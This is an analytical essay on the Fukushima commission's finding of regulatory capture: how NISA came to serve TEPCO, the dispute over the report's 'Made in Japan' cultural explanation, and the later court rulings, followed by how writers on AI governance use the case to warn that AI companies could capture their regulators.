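# The Fukushima finding of regulatory capture and its use as a warning for AI regulators

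## The accident, the commission and the phrase "Made in Japan"

In July 2012 a commission of Japan's parliament, the Diet, published its findings on the nuclear accident that had struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant sixteen months earlier. Its ten members called the accident "manmade" and concluded that Japan's nuclear regulators had come to serve the company they oversaw, and had left its plant exposed to dangers that both sides knew about. Economists and political scientists call this regulatory capture. People who study AI policy worry that AI companies could capture their overseers in much the same way. How relevant the Japanese case is to AI depends on what caused the capture, and the commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, signed two rather different explanations of the cause, one in English and one in Japanese.

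### The accident

At 14:46 on March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck the Pacific coast of northeastern Japan and sent a large tsunami towards the shore (Suzuki, 2026, *Issues for the Second Independent Accident Investigation*). *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (NAIIC, 2012) describes what followed. Three of the plant's six reactors were running, and all three shut down automatically. But a reactor keeps giving off heat after shutdown, and most of the equipment for removing that heat needs electricity. The shaking had cut off power from the grid, and a backup line from another utility could not feed Unit 1 because the sockets did not match. Emergency diesel generators supplied power for less than an hour before the tsunami, which peaked at 15:37, flooded them, along with the wiring and the pumps that drew in seawater for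 cooling.

A station blackout is the loss of AC power from both outside lines and emergency generators. Units 1 and 2 also lost DC power, so the operators had no working instruments and read an incomplete manual by flashlight. According to TEPCO's later analysis, fuel damage began in Unit 1 that evening, in Unit 3 on the morning of March 13 and in Unit 2 on the evening of March 14. Hydrogen explosions wrecked the buildings of Units 1, 3 and 4. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes, and some moved into areas of high radiation because nobody had given them the monitoring data.

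The earthquake's role in the accident was disputed from the start. TEPCO, the plant's operator, attributed the accident to the tsunami alone. The commission thought the earthquake might have cracked a pipe in Unit 1 first and let coolant leak out. Several workers had seen water leaking on the fourth floor of the reactor building. TEPCO had also timed the waves at a gauge 1.5 kilometres offshore, so at least one emergency power supply may have failed before the water reached it. Kurokawa and Ninomiya (2018) acknowledge in *Examining Regulatory Capture* that the evidence was indirect. Nobody could get inside to look, so the commission asked a third party to keep investigating. The cause matters for blame because an operator can try to call a giant tsunami unforeseeable but can hardly say that of an earthquake in Japan. The commission rejected the excuse even for the tsunami, because TEPCO and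 its regulator had both known since 2006 that a wave reaching the level of the site could black out the plant.

### Who answered to whom

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned and ran Fukushima Daiichi. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was responsible for enforcing the safety rules at TEPCO and the other utilities, but it was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power.

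The Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), an advisory body under the Cabinet Office, wrote the safety guidelines and was responsible for overseeing both NISA and the utilities. Kurokawa and Ninomiya trace it to the Science and Technology Agency, which the government had set up in the 1950s to help build the nuclear industry, so its origins were no more independent than NISA's. The utilities dealt with the regulators through the Federation of Electric Power Companies (FEPC), an association of ten private companies that dates from 1952. Its stated purpose was communication and cooperation among its members, but in practice it also lobbied for them.

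### What capture means

Discussions of capture usually start from the economist George Stigler and his 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation". Stigler treated regulation as a product that firms try to buy from politicians with campaign money, jobs and help getting out the vote. An industry has much more at stake in its rules than any single voter, who therefore has little reason to study them. Stigler concluded that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, and that some of his language exaggerated the power of business. His data, on truck weight limits and occupational licensing, could also fit the theory he was attacking, in which governments regulate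 where the public needs it.

Stigler mostly had in mind rules that keep competitors out, whereas the industry at Fukushima wanted fewer rules on itself. A newer definition covers both cases. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a study of industry influence on American AI policy, defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. This excludes bad rules that officials came up with on their own, lobbying that fails, and lobbying that leads to better rules. The paper also stresses that regulators often need industry's knowledge.

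Regulatory capture is hard to prove. It's easy to show that companies talk to their regulators, and often easy to show that a rule is weak, but proving capture also requires showing that the contact led to the weak rule. The three damaged reactors were clear evidence of public harm. To establish the connection, the commission needed records of private dealings between the regulators and the utilities, which neither side had much reason to hand over.

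### The commission

On September 30, 2011, both houses of the Diet unanimously passed the law that created NAIIC, the first independent commission of its kind that the Diet had chartered. Kurokawa, a physician and former president of the Science Council of Japan, chaired it. The other nine members included a seismologist, a former chief prosecutor, a former ambassador to the United Nations and the head of the local business association in Okuma, one of the evacuated towns. The members could request documents and, if they met resistance, ask the Diet to use its investigative powers. They had to use their legal powers against NISA, which had failed to respond to several requests for evidence of its dealings with the operators.

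In six months the commission held more than 900 hours of hearings and interviews with 1,167 people. (The Japanese figure is cumulative, so it counts a person who appeared twice as two.) It questioned 38 key witnesses at 19 public meetings, including former prime minister Naoto Kan and TEPCO's former president, and streamed all but the first meeting online in Japanese and English. More than 10,000 evacuees and 2,400 plant workers answered its surveys. This evidence covers who knew what and when much more thoroughly than it covers the physical state of the reactors.

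In its English summary, NAIIC called the accident "the result of collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO". The commission's Japanese digest, *東京電力福島原子力発電所事故調査委員会 ダイジェスト版* by 国会事故調 (the commission's Japanese short name), instead gives the root cause as a "reversed relationship" between the regulator and the regulated, which made the supervision of nuclear safety collapse. The regulators had become the utilities' *toriko*, or captives.

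"Collusion" suggests parties who scheme together as equals, while the "reversal" in the Japanese version means that the side with formal authority gave way to the side with more knowledge and better connections. The Japanese version is closer to what scholars mean by capture, which requires influence but not conspiracy. It is also the official text and prevails wherever the two differ, according to a disclaimer at the back of the English summary. So "collusion", which English-language accounts tend to repeat, probably deserves less weight than it gets.

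Both versions agree that the root causes lay in organisations and rules rather than in the competence of particular people. The commission believed that replacing people or renaming the agencies would not prevent another accident, because the system that let officials justify their actions and keep no records would remain. Kurokawa and Ninomiya argue that if the structure stays, the next people to hold the same posts can easily make the same mistakes.

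### Two prefaces

The English summary opens with a message from Kurokawa, who wrote that the disaster was "Made in Japan" and that this must be admitted "very painfully". He found its fundamental causes in "the ingrained conventions of Japanese culture" and listed reflexive obedience, reluctance to question authority, devotion to "sticking with the program", groupism and insularity. He thought the result might well have been the same if other Japanese people had held the same jobs.

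Japanese readers got a different preface, which omits the phrase "Made in Japan" and uses the term "regulatory capture" in both Japanese and English. Kurokawa dated the root cause to the era of rapid economic growth, when politicians, bureaucrats and business leaders pursued common goals as national policy and became entangled in regulatory capture. As background, he described almost fifty years of one-party rule, and ministries and companies that hired graduates in yearly batches, promoted them by seniority and kept them for life. People promoted this way learned to follow precedent and protect their organisation. This preface also refers to culture, since Kurokawa wrote of a Japanese "mindset" that took these arrangements for granted, but he tied that mindset to a particular system of hiring and promotion, which a country can change.

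Kurokawa said little at the time about why the two differ. According to Nakai's July 2012 Asahi Shimbun article, *Western media*, he told reporters who asked at a news conference that a Japanese person would understand by reading the original. On his blog, Kurokawa noted that the two summaries were similar in length but different in content, which does little to explain the difference. Okumura (2012), writing on a University of Tokyo mailing list, thought the English message looked like the work of a professional writer and native speaker, composed nearly from scratch. This is a guess based on style, but it is plausible because the English summary appeared on the same day as the Japanese report.

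### The dispute over culture

The English preface drew objections within days. In the Financial Times, *Stop blaming Fukushima on Japan's culture* (Curtis, 2012) called the appeal to culture "the ultimate cop-out". Curtis, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued that if culture explains what people did, nobody has to take responsibility for it. He gave two examples that count against the idea that obedience runs deep in Japan. Masao Yoshida, the plant manager, disobeyed orders not to cool the reactors with seawater, and the commission itself was a group of Japanese people who wrote a report lambasting authority. Curtis also argued that putting the organisation ahead of the public is not uniquely Japanese, because he saw the same thing in the American financial crisis after the collapse of Lehman Brothers.

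Others objected that the preface obscured the useful part of the findings. Katz (2012), in *Telling foreigners Japanese culture caused Fukushima*, found the preface fatalistic because the disaster came from specific errors that people could have corrected. Ikeda, in *Was the Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident “Made in Japan”?*, observed that the Japanese term for regulatory capture is a translation from English, and that if the cause were peculiar to the Japanese, nuclear plants everywhere else would be safe. Daniel Aldrich, a specialist in disaster recovery, made a similar point about *amakudari*, the custom by which retiring officials take senior jobs in industry. He said in Scientific American's *Fukushima Disaster Blame Belongs with Top Leaders at Utilities, Government and Regulators* (2012) that it is "not specific to Japan" and is common wherever bureaucracies are large.

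Some of the industry read the preface as its critics had feared. On the day the commission's report came out, World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'* (2012), from the nuclear trade press, reported that the commission had singled out no organisation as responsible, "but rather Japanese culture itself". But the same article names TEPCO, NISA, NSC and METI and describes what each failed to do.

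The Financial Times, as Nakai reports, recalled that Japanese policymakers and engineers had blamed the 1986 Chernobyl accident on Soviet failings and asked too few questions about their own plants. Clark (2012) describes a similar attitude in *My time in Japan's closed nuclear village*. A foreigner who sat on Japan's nuclear safety committees for three years in the decade before the Fukushima accident, he repeatedly heard that the United States and the Soviet Union lacked Japan's thoroughness. He called this "made-in-Japan complacency", so he did think there was something Japanese about the disaster. But any country can hold the belief he describes, that accidents come from other nations' characters.

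Some people on the same mailing list objected to dismissing culture as an explanation. Witt (2012) complained that critics were ignoring a large scientific literature on the subject, and Slater (2012) found Curtis's argument about culture as a moral excuse conceptually confused. This objection has some merit, because saying that a habit made an accident more likely doesn't excuse the people who had the habit.

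Another weakness of Curtis's complaint about responsibility is that it applies equally to the commission's structural explanation. Without the reference to nationality, the sentence about "other Japanese" is very nearly the commission's main thesis, that different people in the same posts would have done the same. Kurokawa and Ninomiya answer that the commission did criticise leaders in the government, TEPCO and NISA, and that the responsibility of individuals calls for a separate inquiry. That separation is reasonable, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who wanted the individuals responsible to be named.

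Kurokawa and Ninomiya are clearer that the lesson is not only for Japan. They write that culture need not be static, and that "the structures of groupthink and collusion can form in many places around the world." Groupthink is the psychologist Irving Janis's term for the tendency of cohesive groups to talk themselves into agreement and discourage dissent. Kurokawa and Ninomiya still think Japan was especially prone to it, but their evidence for a national habit, that Japanese people at a dinner give their company's name before their own, is fairly thin. They explain the mechanism better. An engineer who expects to spend a whole career at one company, and who would struggle to find a job at another, risks a lot by contradicting the boss, and that could be true in any country.

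Wei and colleagues list "cultural capture" among the ways an industry can influence policymakers. They use the term for the influence of shared backgrounds, personal networks and status. This is the culture of a professional circle, and Curtis granted that Japan's "nuclear village", the closed world of utilities, officials and experts, had such a culture.

The findings give a regulator in another country, or of another technology, reason to change only if the fundamental cause was the arrangement of institutions rather than national character. In that case, it can check whether it sits inside a ministry that promotes the industry, whether its staff know enough to contradict the companies, and whether outsiders can see the records. One accident in Japan can't show how much Japanese habits added to these conditions, because both were present. But the conditions can exist without the habits,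 and the commission documented the conditions in far more detail.

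## How the regulator came to serve the operator

### Two regulators with little independence

NISA was part of METI, and according to NAIIC, the main purpose of the laws it enforced was to promote nuclear power. METI's minister held the strongest legal power over a plant. The Supreme Court of Japan explained in *Judgments of the Supreme Court* (2022) that the minister could order a utility to repair, alter or relocate equipment that fell short of the technical standards, or to stop using it. Any such order would have set back the minister's own energy policy.

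The commission concluded that NSC's oversight of NISA did not work either. Kenkichi Hirose, one of the commission's witnesses, had served both as head of NISA and as secretary general of NSC. A private inquiry organised by Yoichi Funabashi, a former newspaper editor, found that nobody had clearly divided the work between the two bodies. According to *Lessons From Fukushima* (Lukner and Sakaki, 2013), a comparison of the four main Japanese investigations, the inquiry called the result a "state of unaccountability".

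The regulators also knew less than the companies did, and NAIIC named lack of expertise as a cause of the capture. Officials who can't check a company's calculations mostly have to take them on trust. The Funabashi inquiry pointed to the utilities' far larger resources and to the Japanese civil service's preference for generalists. After hearing from Richard Meserve, a former chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, NAIIC contrasted Japan's rotating officials with the American agency, where most employees spend their whole careers on nuclear safety. The lack of knowledge became obvious during the accident, when Prime Minister Kan asked whether pumping seawater into Unit 1 could restart the chain reaction. According to the government's own inquiry, neither NISA's deputy head nor NSC's chairman gave him a proper answer.

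### Rules on the utilities' terms

In 1991 an NSC panel decided that the utilities should use their own "technical competency" and "expertise" to design measures against severe accidents, the kind that damage a reactor core. The authorities would not regulate the details. The utilities' measures covered internal causes such as operator error but left out earthquakes and tsunamis. Some of the equipment for severe accidents was also weaker than the ordinary safety equipment it was meant to back up.

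Because the measures were voluntary, the utilities were able to bargain over them through FEPC. When the regulators began to favor binding rules in 2010, following other countries, FEPC lobbied hard to delay the change. NAIIC found that the utilities wanted to avoid backfits, which would interrupt the running of existing reactors, and lawsuits. A new safety requirement could presumably help a plaintiff argue that the old plants had not been safe enough.

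The regulators had their own reasons to go along. They had assured the public for years that nuclear power was safe, so a shutdown over safety would have embarrassed them too. When NSC began revising its disaster guidelines in 2006 to match new international standards, it worried that residents would ask why they suddenly needed more protection, and that their concern would spread to a project for using plutonium fuel. The review was still going on when the accident happened. NSC was protecting its own past assurances, which made it easy to lobby, but the industry may not have had to ask for anything, so this is not quite capture in Wei and colleagues' sense of the word.

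The best evidence of collusion concerns station blackouts. According to NAIIC, NISA told the operating companies that they didn't need to consider a blackout, because the probability was small and other measures were in place. It then asked them to write a report justifying this conclusion. The commission had to use its legal powers to get this evidence. Leaving blackouts out of the planning had severe consequences. TEPCO's emergency manual, as Kurokawa and Ninomiya point out, had no instructions for a prolonged blackout and assumed that plant staff would be able to read their instruments.

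Haruki Madarame, the chairman of the NSC, described a similar pattern when he testified on February 15, 2012. According to the news site Eco-Business, he called it a "convoy system" in which the utilities proposed the cheapest safety standards, the authorities approved them, and the utilities then used the approval to justify doing nothing more. Madarame also admitted that the NSC's guidelines were defective. The one for judging reactor sites dated from 1964. He had some reason to spread the blame, but his testimony is more credible because he was criticising a system that included his own agency.

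The standard for tsunamis came from outside the government. In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for estimating the highest wave a plant should expect. Engineers take the past tsunami that most affected the site and build a fault model that best reproduces its recorded heights. They then vary the model's conditions to allow for uncertainty. The estimate depends heavily on which past earthquakes they consider relevant. For Fukushima, TEPCO assumed that no major tsunami earthquake would occur off the prefecture's coast. NAIIC found that the society had settled on the method through an unclear process, with improper involvement by the power companies, and that NISA adopted it without checking whether it was valid.

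Outsiders had little chance of noticing this, because NISA did not publish its evaluations of the plant's tsunami defences or its instructions to reconsider them. NISA also kept no records, which limits what can now be proved. It may have pressed TEPCO harder in private than the surviving evidence suggests.

### The seismic backcheck

TEPCO's reassessment of Fukushima Daiichi against newer earthquake standards is the most clearly dated example of the regulator's laxity. The designers of Unit 1 in the 1960s allowed for shaking of 265 gal (centimetres per second squared), a little over a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, because they believed the area had minimal seismic activity. NAIIC called this figure remarkably low.

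NSC issued a guideline for earthquake-resistant design in 1981 and revised it in September 2006. NISA then instructed the utilities to check their existing plants against the revised guideline. In March 2008 TEPCO submitted an interim report on Unit 5, in which it assumed shaking of 600 gal and declared the unit's earthquake protection safe. The report covered the reactor building and only seven of the many other important safety installations, but NISA accepted it in 2009. In June 2009 TEPCO submitted similarly limited reports on the other five units.

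June 2009 was also the official deadline for the final reports, but TEPCO decided on its own to move it to January 2016. TEPCO had learned from the interim work that the plant needed many reinforcements, yet by March 2011 it had added none to Units 1 to 3. NISA knew the reinforcements were necessary but did not make TEPCO add them. After the accident, TEPCO and NISA both confirmed that some important pipes and supports in Unit 5, the unit covered in the first interim report, had not met the standard.

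The utilities had to carry out backchecks but had no legal duty to backfit, which gave them an incentive to leave the backchecks unfinished. Finishing one would produce a list of expensive repairs that a company's opponents could use in court, and the company could go on running its reactors without finishing. The minister could still have ordered work under the Electricity Business Act, but only after finding that the plant fell short of the technical standards, and an unfinished backcheck made that finding easier to avoid.

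The earthquake's role in the accident is disputed, so it's uncertain how much the missing reinforcements mattered. But the 2006 guideline also required the utilities to check their plants against tsunamis, and the delay in those checks looks more serious.

### The tsunami warnings

In *TEPCO and its governance*, Okuyama (2026) uses testimony and prosecutors' files to reconstruct what TEPCO knew. These became public between 2017 and 2019, well after the commission had finished. In July 2002 the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion warned that a magnitude-8 tsunami earthquake could occur anywhere along a long stretch of the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. It put the probability at around 20% within 30 years. TEPCO's civil engineers decided around December 2007 to use this assessment in the backcheck. The following spring a TEPCO subsidiary calculated that a tsunami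 could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, where the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above the sea.

The engineers began to study a breakwater and a seawall. On July 31, 2008, Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers for more research and to keep the old design height until the results came in. Toshiaki Sakai, the engineers' group manager, saw this as "buying time", and his subordinate Makoto Takao testified that he "lost heart". Masao Yoshida, the future plant manager, headed their department and had also doubted that the government's assessment was solid enough to base a design on. His deputy, Kazuhiko Yamashita, told prosecutors that there were no particular scientific grounds for overruling the engineers.

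A year later the engineers proposed a team from several departments to work on countermeasures, and TEPCO rejected that too. When Sakai raised the problem with another manager, the manager replied that the manufacturers were busy and could hardly plan for a tsunami of undetermined height. The height was undetermined only because Muto had sent the question out for study.

This evidence weakens the case for capture as a complete explanation. TEPCO's managers decided internally to postpone the work, a mistake they could have made without a compliant regulator. Still, the engineers wanted a seawall because they thought the backcheck would require it. If NISA had enforced the June 2009 deadline, TEPCO would have had to accept the 15.7-metre figure or defend a lower one.

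TEPCO also tried to influence the science. In February 2011 a NISA examiner told Takao that the agency might issue instructions to the operators, depending on the Earthquake Headquarters' next assessment. On March 3, TEPCO and other utilities met officials of the Ministry of Education, which ran the headquarters' secretariat. TEPCO asked them to change wording that could suggest that earthquakes like the ancient Jogan earthquake, which had sent a huge tsunami onto this coast, had struck repeatedly. A new sentence in the March 8 draft said the data were insufficient to tell. The edit can't have contributed to the accident, because the earthquake struck on March 11, only three days after the draft, and the new sentence may have been fair. Okuyama objects that a company with a stake in the answer asked for the change in private. The examiner's remark suggests that NISA had not entirely given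 up on regulating TEPCO.

### Capture or weakness

NAIIC was one of four major investigations, and not all of the others found capture. Lukner and Sakaki describe considerable mistrust among the people who set them up. The opposition Liberal Democratic Party, which had governed while every Japanese reactor was built, suspected that the cabinet's inquiry would blame the party. That inquiry was hard on TEPCO and fairly gentle with the regulators. It found the government's preparations reasonable "to a certain extent", given the logic of public administration, and a few passages suggest that it saw the agencies as short of staff, technical knowledge and authority. It said little about the agencies' ties with the utilities, although it recommended separating regulation from the promotion of nuclear power.

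The Funabashi inquiry agreed with NAIIC that the disaster was "man-made", but put more weight on the "safety myth", the belief that a severe accident could not happen in Japan, which it traced to the 1950s. It also reported that in 2006 a TEPCO department had simulated a tsunami larger than the company had assumed, and that senior officials had dismissed the result as "academic". But TEPCO's top executives refused to speak to the inquiry or give it documents.

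TEPCO insisted in its in-house investigation that nobody could have anticipated such a tsunami and that its safety measures had passed every government inspection. Madarame had described almost exactly this excuse. An outside panel was supposed to verify the work, but its chairman conceded that the panel had no authority over the company and hadn't attended any of the hearings. After a public outcry, TEPCO disavowed many of these claims in late 2012 and early 2013.

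Three of the four inquiries agreed that TEPCO and the regulators had prepared badly but disagreed about why. A weak regulator can look much like a captured one, since both approve inadequate reports and let deadlines pass. Either weakness or capture could explain the backcheck. The blackout episode is harder to explain as weakness, because NISA offered the exemption and then asked for the reasons for it. NAIIC's legal powers probably explain why it found more evidence of collusion than the cabinet's inquiry did.

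It is also unclear who captured whom. NAIIC called the regulators captives, but it also criticised TEPCO for "obeying and relying upon" METI. TEPCO was very obedient during the accident. On March 14, engineers at the plant and at head office wanted to vent Unit 2's containment before injecting water. Madarame had suggested the opposite order, and TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu, who had never specialised in nuclear engineering, told Yoshida to follow Madarame's suggestion. The same morning, TEPCO withheld news of rising pressure in Unit 3 because NISA had forbidden the company to release it.

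These two accounts are compatible if TEPCO resisted the government over rules that would cost it money and deferred to it when someone had to take responsibility. The Funabashi inquiry described nuclear power in Japan as a national policy carried out by private companies, which let the companies say they had met the government's standards. On this view, the state's commitment to nuclear power came first, and the utilities' influence grew out of it. This differs from Stigler's account, in which an industry acquires its regulation from politicians. If so, keeping lobbyists away from NISA would not have been enough.

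### The reactors that survived

NISA also regulated Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant, which is further north on the same coast and went through the same earthquake and tsunami without a major accident. NAIIC attributed this to "lucky coincidence", as it did the survival of the Tokai Daini plant to the south, saying that neither plant had prepared properly for a tsunami. A critic could reply that capture can't fully explain the meltdowns, because Onagawa survived under the same regulator, and that differences between operators and sites must have mattered more.

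Fukushima Daiichi itself offers a closer comparison, because its reactors shared an operator as well as a regulator. Units 5 and 6 stood 13 metres above the sea, three metres higher than the others, and the water around their buildings was only about 0.5 to 1.5 metres deep. An air-cooled diesel generator at Unit 6 kept working, and neither reactor suffered core damage. The higher ground and the working generator did much to determine which reactors melted down. Capture probably mattered less directly, because it meant that nobody made TEPCO give the lower reactors the protection that Units 5 and 6 got partly from their site.

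### What the courts decided

Evacuees sued the state for failing to use its powers over TEPCO, and in 2020 the Sendai High Court found in their favour. The Supreme Court reversed that decision on June 17, 2022. The majority reasoned that if the minister had ordered TEPCO to act on the 2002 earthquake assessment, TEPCO would probably have built a seawall designed for the estimated 15.7-metre tsunami, because Japanese practice was to keep water off the site. In that estimate, water came over the site only from the southeast and was about 2.6 metres deep near the buildings. In the real tsunami, water also came from the east and was up to 5.5 metres deep. The court concluded that the wall would very likely have failed, so it could not find that an order would have prevented the accident.

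The court left open whether the tsunami was foreseeable, although ABC News' *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis* (2022) reported that it had found the tsunami unforeseeable. Justice Mamoru Miura dissented. According to Stars and Stripes (2022), he thought a seawall and waterproofing of the main facilities could together have averted the accident, and he accused the government of failing to keep up with the latest findings. Even Justice Hiroyuki Kanno, who sided with the majority, found both TEPCO and the state "excessively slow" to examine the 2002 assessment.

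Kanno rejected the argument about waterproofing because experts had hardly discussed it before 2011. He compared the state to a hospital that lacks a treatment no other hospital uses. This is reasonable as a test of negligence, but the court took the practice of the time as given, so its reasoning doesn't address the commission's question of how that practice had come about. NISA's job was closer to setting the rules for all the hospitals, and the commission complained that the utilities had helped to keep those rules weak.

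The ruling also has little bearing on preparation for a blackout, which doesn't depend on predicting the height of a wave. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States ordered its nuclear plants to take extra security measures, including those in a section of the order known as B.5.b. NAIIC believed that the accident might have been preventable if NISA had passed the B.5.b measures on and TEPCO had adopted them. TEPCO's own inquiry reached much the same conclusion, although the company had an interest in blaming NISA. This is probably the commission's strongest causal argument, but it establishes only that the measures may have prevented the accident.

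In a separate case brought by TEPCO's shareholders, the Tokyo District Court found former executives liable to the company for 13 trillion yen (about $90 billion) in July 2022. The court said that work to keep water out of key areas, including making reactor buildings watertight, could have prevented the disaster, ABC News reports. The judges considered the 2002 assessment scientifically reliable and called Muto's delay "unforgivable", according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). The Tokyo High Court overturned the award in June 2025 because it found the tsunami unforeseeable, as JURIST reports in *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*.

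The criminal case had already ended on March 5, 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and Ichiro Takekuro, another former vice president. The court held that a tsunami of that size was unforeseeable, Newsday reports, and doubted the credibility of the 2002 assessment, according to Japan Press Weekly (2025), a Communist Party publication that criticized the decision. These rulings count against the claim that the executives plainly should have expected such a wave. But the commission's case requires only that TEPCO and NISA knew what water at the level of the site would do and that neither had prepared for it.

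## How writers on AI governance use the case

The commission's report has had little direct influence on writing about AI. Many authors compare AI with nuclear technology, and many warn that AI companies could capture their regulators, but very few use Fukushima to connect these ideas. No prominent work on AI governance appears to name the commission, Kurokawa or NISA. A few texts each use part of the story, but readers have to make the rest of the comparison themselves.

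### Nuclear power as a model and as a warning

Writers on AI policy who draw on nuclear history mostly look to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Three of the four groups in the review concern the early years of nuclear technology, international security and international institutions. The fourth and newest concerns domestic safety regulation. Hatz calls this group "quite optimistic" because these writers look to agencies like the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for methods that AI regulators could adapt. The review doesn't discuss Fukushima or regulatory capture.

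Commentators outside academia also tend to treat the nuclear industry as an example to follow. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, wants AI companies to adopt the nuclear industry's layers of redundant safeguards. He is mainly worried about human error inside the companies. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, goes further and presents the nuclear industry as one that managed to regulate itself. He argues that AI companies have a reason to act together because recklessness at one can hurt the others.

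*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring advanced AI, uses Fukushima as an example of how major nuclear accidents have turned the public and regulators against a country's whole nuclear industry. Nearly all of Japan's reactors shut down for several years afterward. The paper describes how American nuclear operators police one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which once got a plant owner's top executives fired by leaking damaging information to the regulator.

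But the Japanese utilities also shared an interest in avoiding an accident, and they used their association to lobby against binding rules. The insurance paper describes a regulator's power to revoke licences as an important backstop for the American system, so the success of self-regulation there may depend on a regulator that the industry hasn't captured.

Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, come closest to the commission's diagnosis. They write that capture has marked the history of nuclear regulation, and blame insufficient separation between regulators and those who develop or promote the technology. They want whoever oversees AI to avoid capture and to have their own independent experts. But their subject is the use of AI in nuclear plants and research, and they cite Fukushima as an example of design decisions that contributed to an accident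 decades later, rather than as an example of capture.

Other writers who warn of capture use different disasters. *Regulatory Capture* (2026), a blog post, starts with the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the 2008 financial crisis and ends with AI. An opinion piece in the Greek newspaper To Vima draws its lessons for AI from Chernobyl.

### Uncomfortable knowledge

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct use of Fukushima as a warning about AI governance. It draws on work by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that Japan's nuclear governance before the accident encouraged "automated decision making" and the "strategic overlooking" of "uncomfortable knowledge". Serious safety problems could persist while everyone complied with the formal procedures. Kierans and colleagues say this contributed directly to the disaster.

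They then apply the idea to AI systems that companies use internally. A company may run its most advanced system in-house for a long time before releasing it, and use it to help develop the next one. The system may have broad permissions, and outside regulators may not be able to see it. Kierans and colleagues worry that such a company could follow its procedures and still overlook signs of danger, as happened in Japan.

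The passage is short and relies on a single study. It also concerns a slightly different failure from capture, because people inside a company can overlook uncomfortable knowledge without a regulator's involvement. TEPCO's managers did so when they sent the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate away for more research. Still, the worry about internal use seems well placed, because a regulator may not know about AI systems that a company uses only internally, whereas NISA knew where the reactors were.

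Kierans and colleagues want companies to document how they weigh risks against other goals, under a stronger version of the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary standard from the US government's standards agency. They argue that even voluntary standards can have legal force in America, where courts judge negligence by reasonable practice rather than common practice. Their example is a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver, in which the court did not accept the excuse that most tugboats had none either. Japan's Supreme Court reasoned almost the opposite way in 2022, when it took the customary reliance on seawalls as given.

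### The argument for expecting capture

Nobody seems to have set out the full argument from Fukushima to AI, but it is easy enough to assemble:

1. AI companies hold most of the expertise needed to judge their systems.
2. Overseers depend on the companies for access to those systems and, to some extent, for staff.
3. Governments want the AI industry to grow.
4. So oversight may stop restraining the companies, even while the offices, guidelines and reports remain.

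Kurokawa has described the Fukushima accident as a failure of governance rather than of technology. If he is right, the comparison with AI regulation can hold even if AI doesn't resemble a nuclear plant.

Decent evidence supports the first premise. Experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues said that companies withhold important information, and one pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to fight over technical details, and compared arguing with them on those details to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

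Kierans and colleagues observe that safety is verified mostly by the companies or by evaluators under contract to test finished products. An academic told Wei and colleagues that some government posts have no public funding or need outside money, which companies can help provide. An executive at an American advocacy group compared AI with the nuclear industry of the 1950s. The executive thought that few credible experts on AI policy are independent of the industry and would stay out of it after working in government.

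*New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes governments moving toward lighter AI regulation in early 2025. The president of the European Commission promised to reduce bureaucratic hurdles, and France reportedly wanted the EU's AI Act to focus more on innovation and less on potential harms than its drafters had expected. These changes are milder than Japan's arrangement before Fukushima, in which one ministry both promoted nuclear power and housed its regulator.

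The conclusion doesn't necessarily follow. Regulators of many complicated industries depend on companies for knowledge and work under governments that want growth, and not all of them stop doing their jobs. *Regulatory Capture* gives food safety in Sweden, South Korea and Singapore as examples of regulation that has stayed fairly independent. It credits public attention, careers that don't run mainly through the industry, and enough money for technical independence. The post gives no details, so these examples prove little, but they suggest that the argument leaves out the pressures against capture. Its premises describe a situation in which capture is easy, but whether capture happens also depends on those pressures.

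### What studies of AI companies have found

Two studies have tried to examine capture in AI policy directly, and neither team had anything like the commission's power to demand documents.

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024. They showed each expert a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting, or steering what policymakers discuss and how they frame it, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10 and the management of information in nine. The media and the status of industry figures each came up in seven.

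These numbers show which channels the experts noticed, but they don't measure how much any channel changed a policy. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was captured at the time. The researchers recruited partly through personal referrals and approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They also found it hard to say what capture would look like, because the experts named 14 different goals that regulation ought to serve.

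Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, used news reports instead. They listed 27 mechanisms in five categories, from lobbying and bribery to hyping technologies, and looked for them in 100 articles. Twenty-five articles came from a collection that researchers had built in a private forum, and 75 were Reuters stories published around three international AI summits. The team found 249 instances of the mechanisms across 89 of the articles. Evading the law was the most common category apart from attempts to shape public debate. The most common justification for weaker rules was that regulation stifles innovation.

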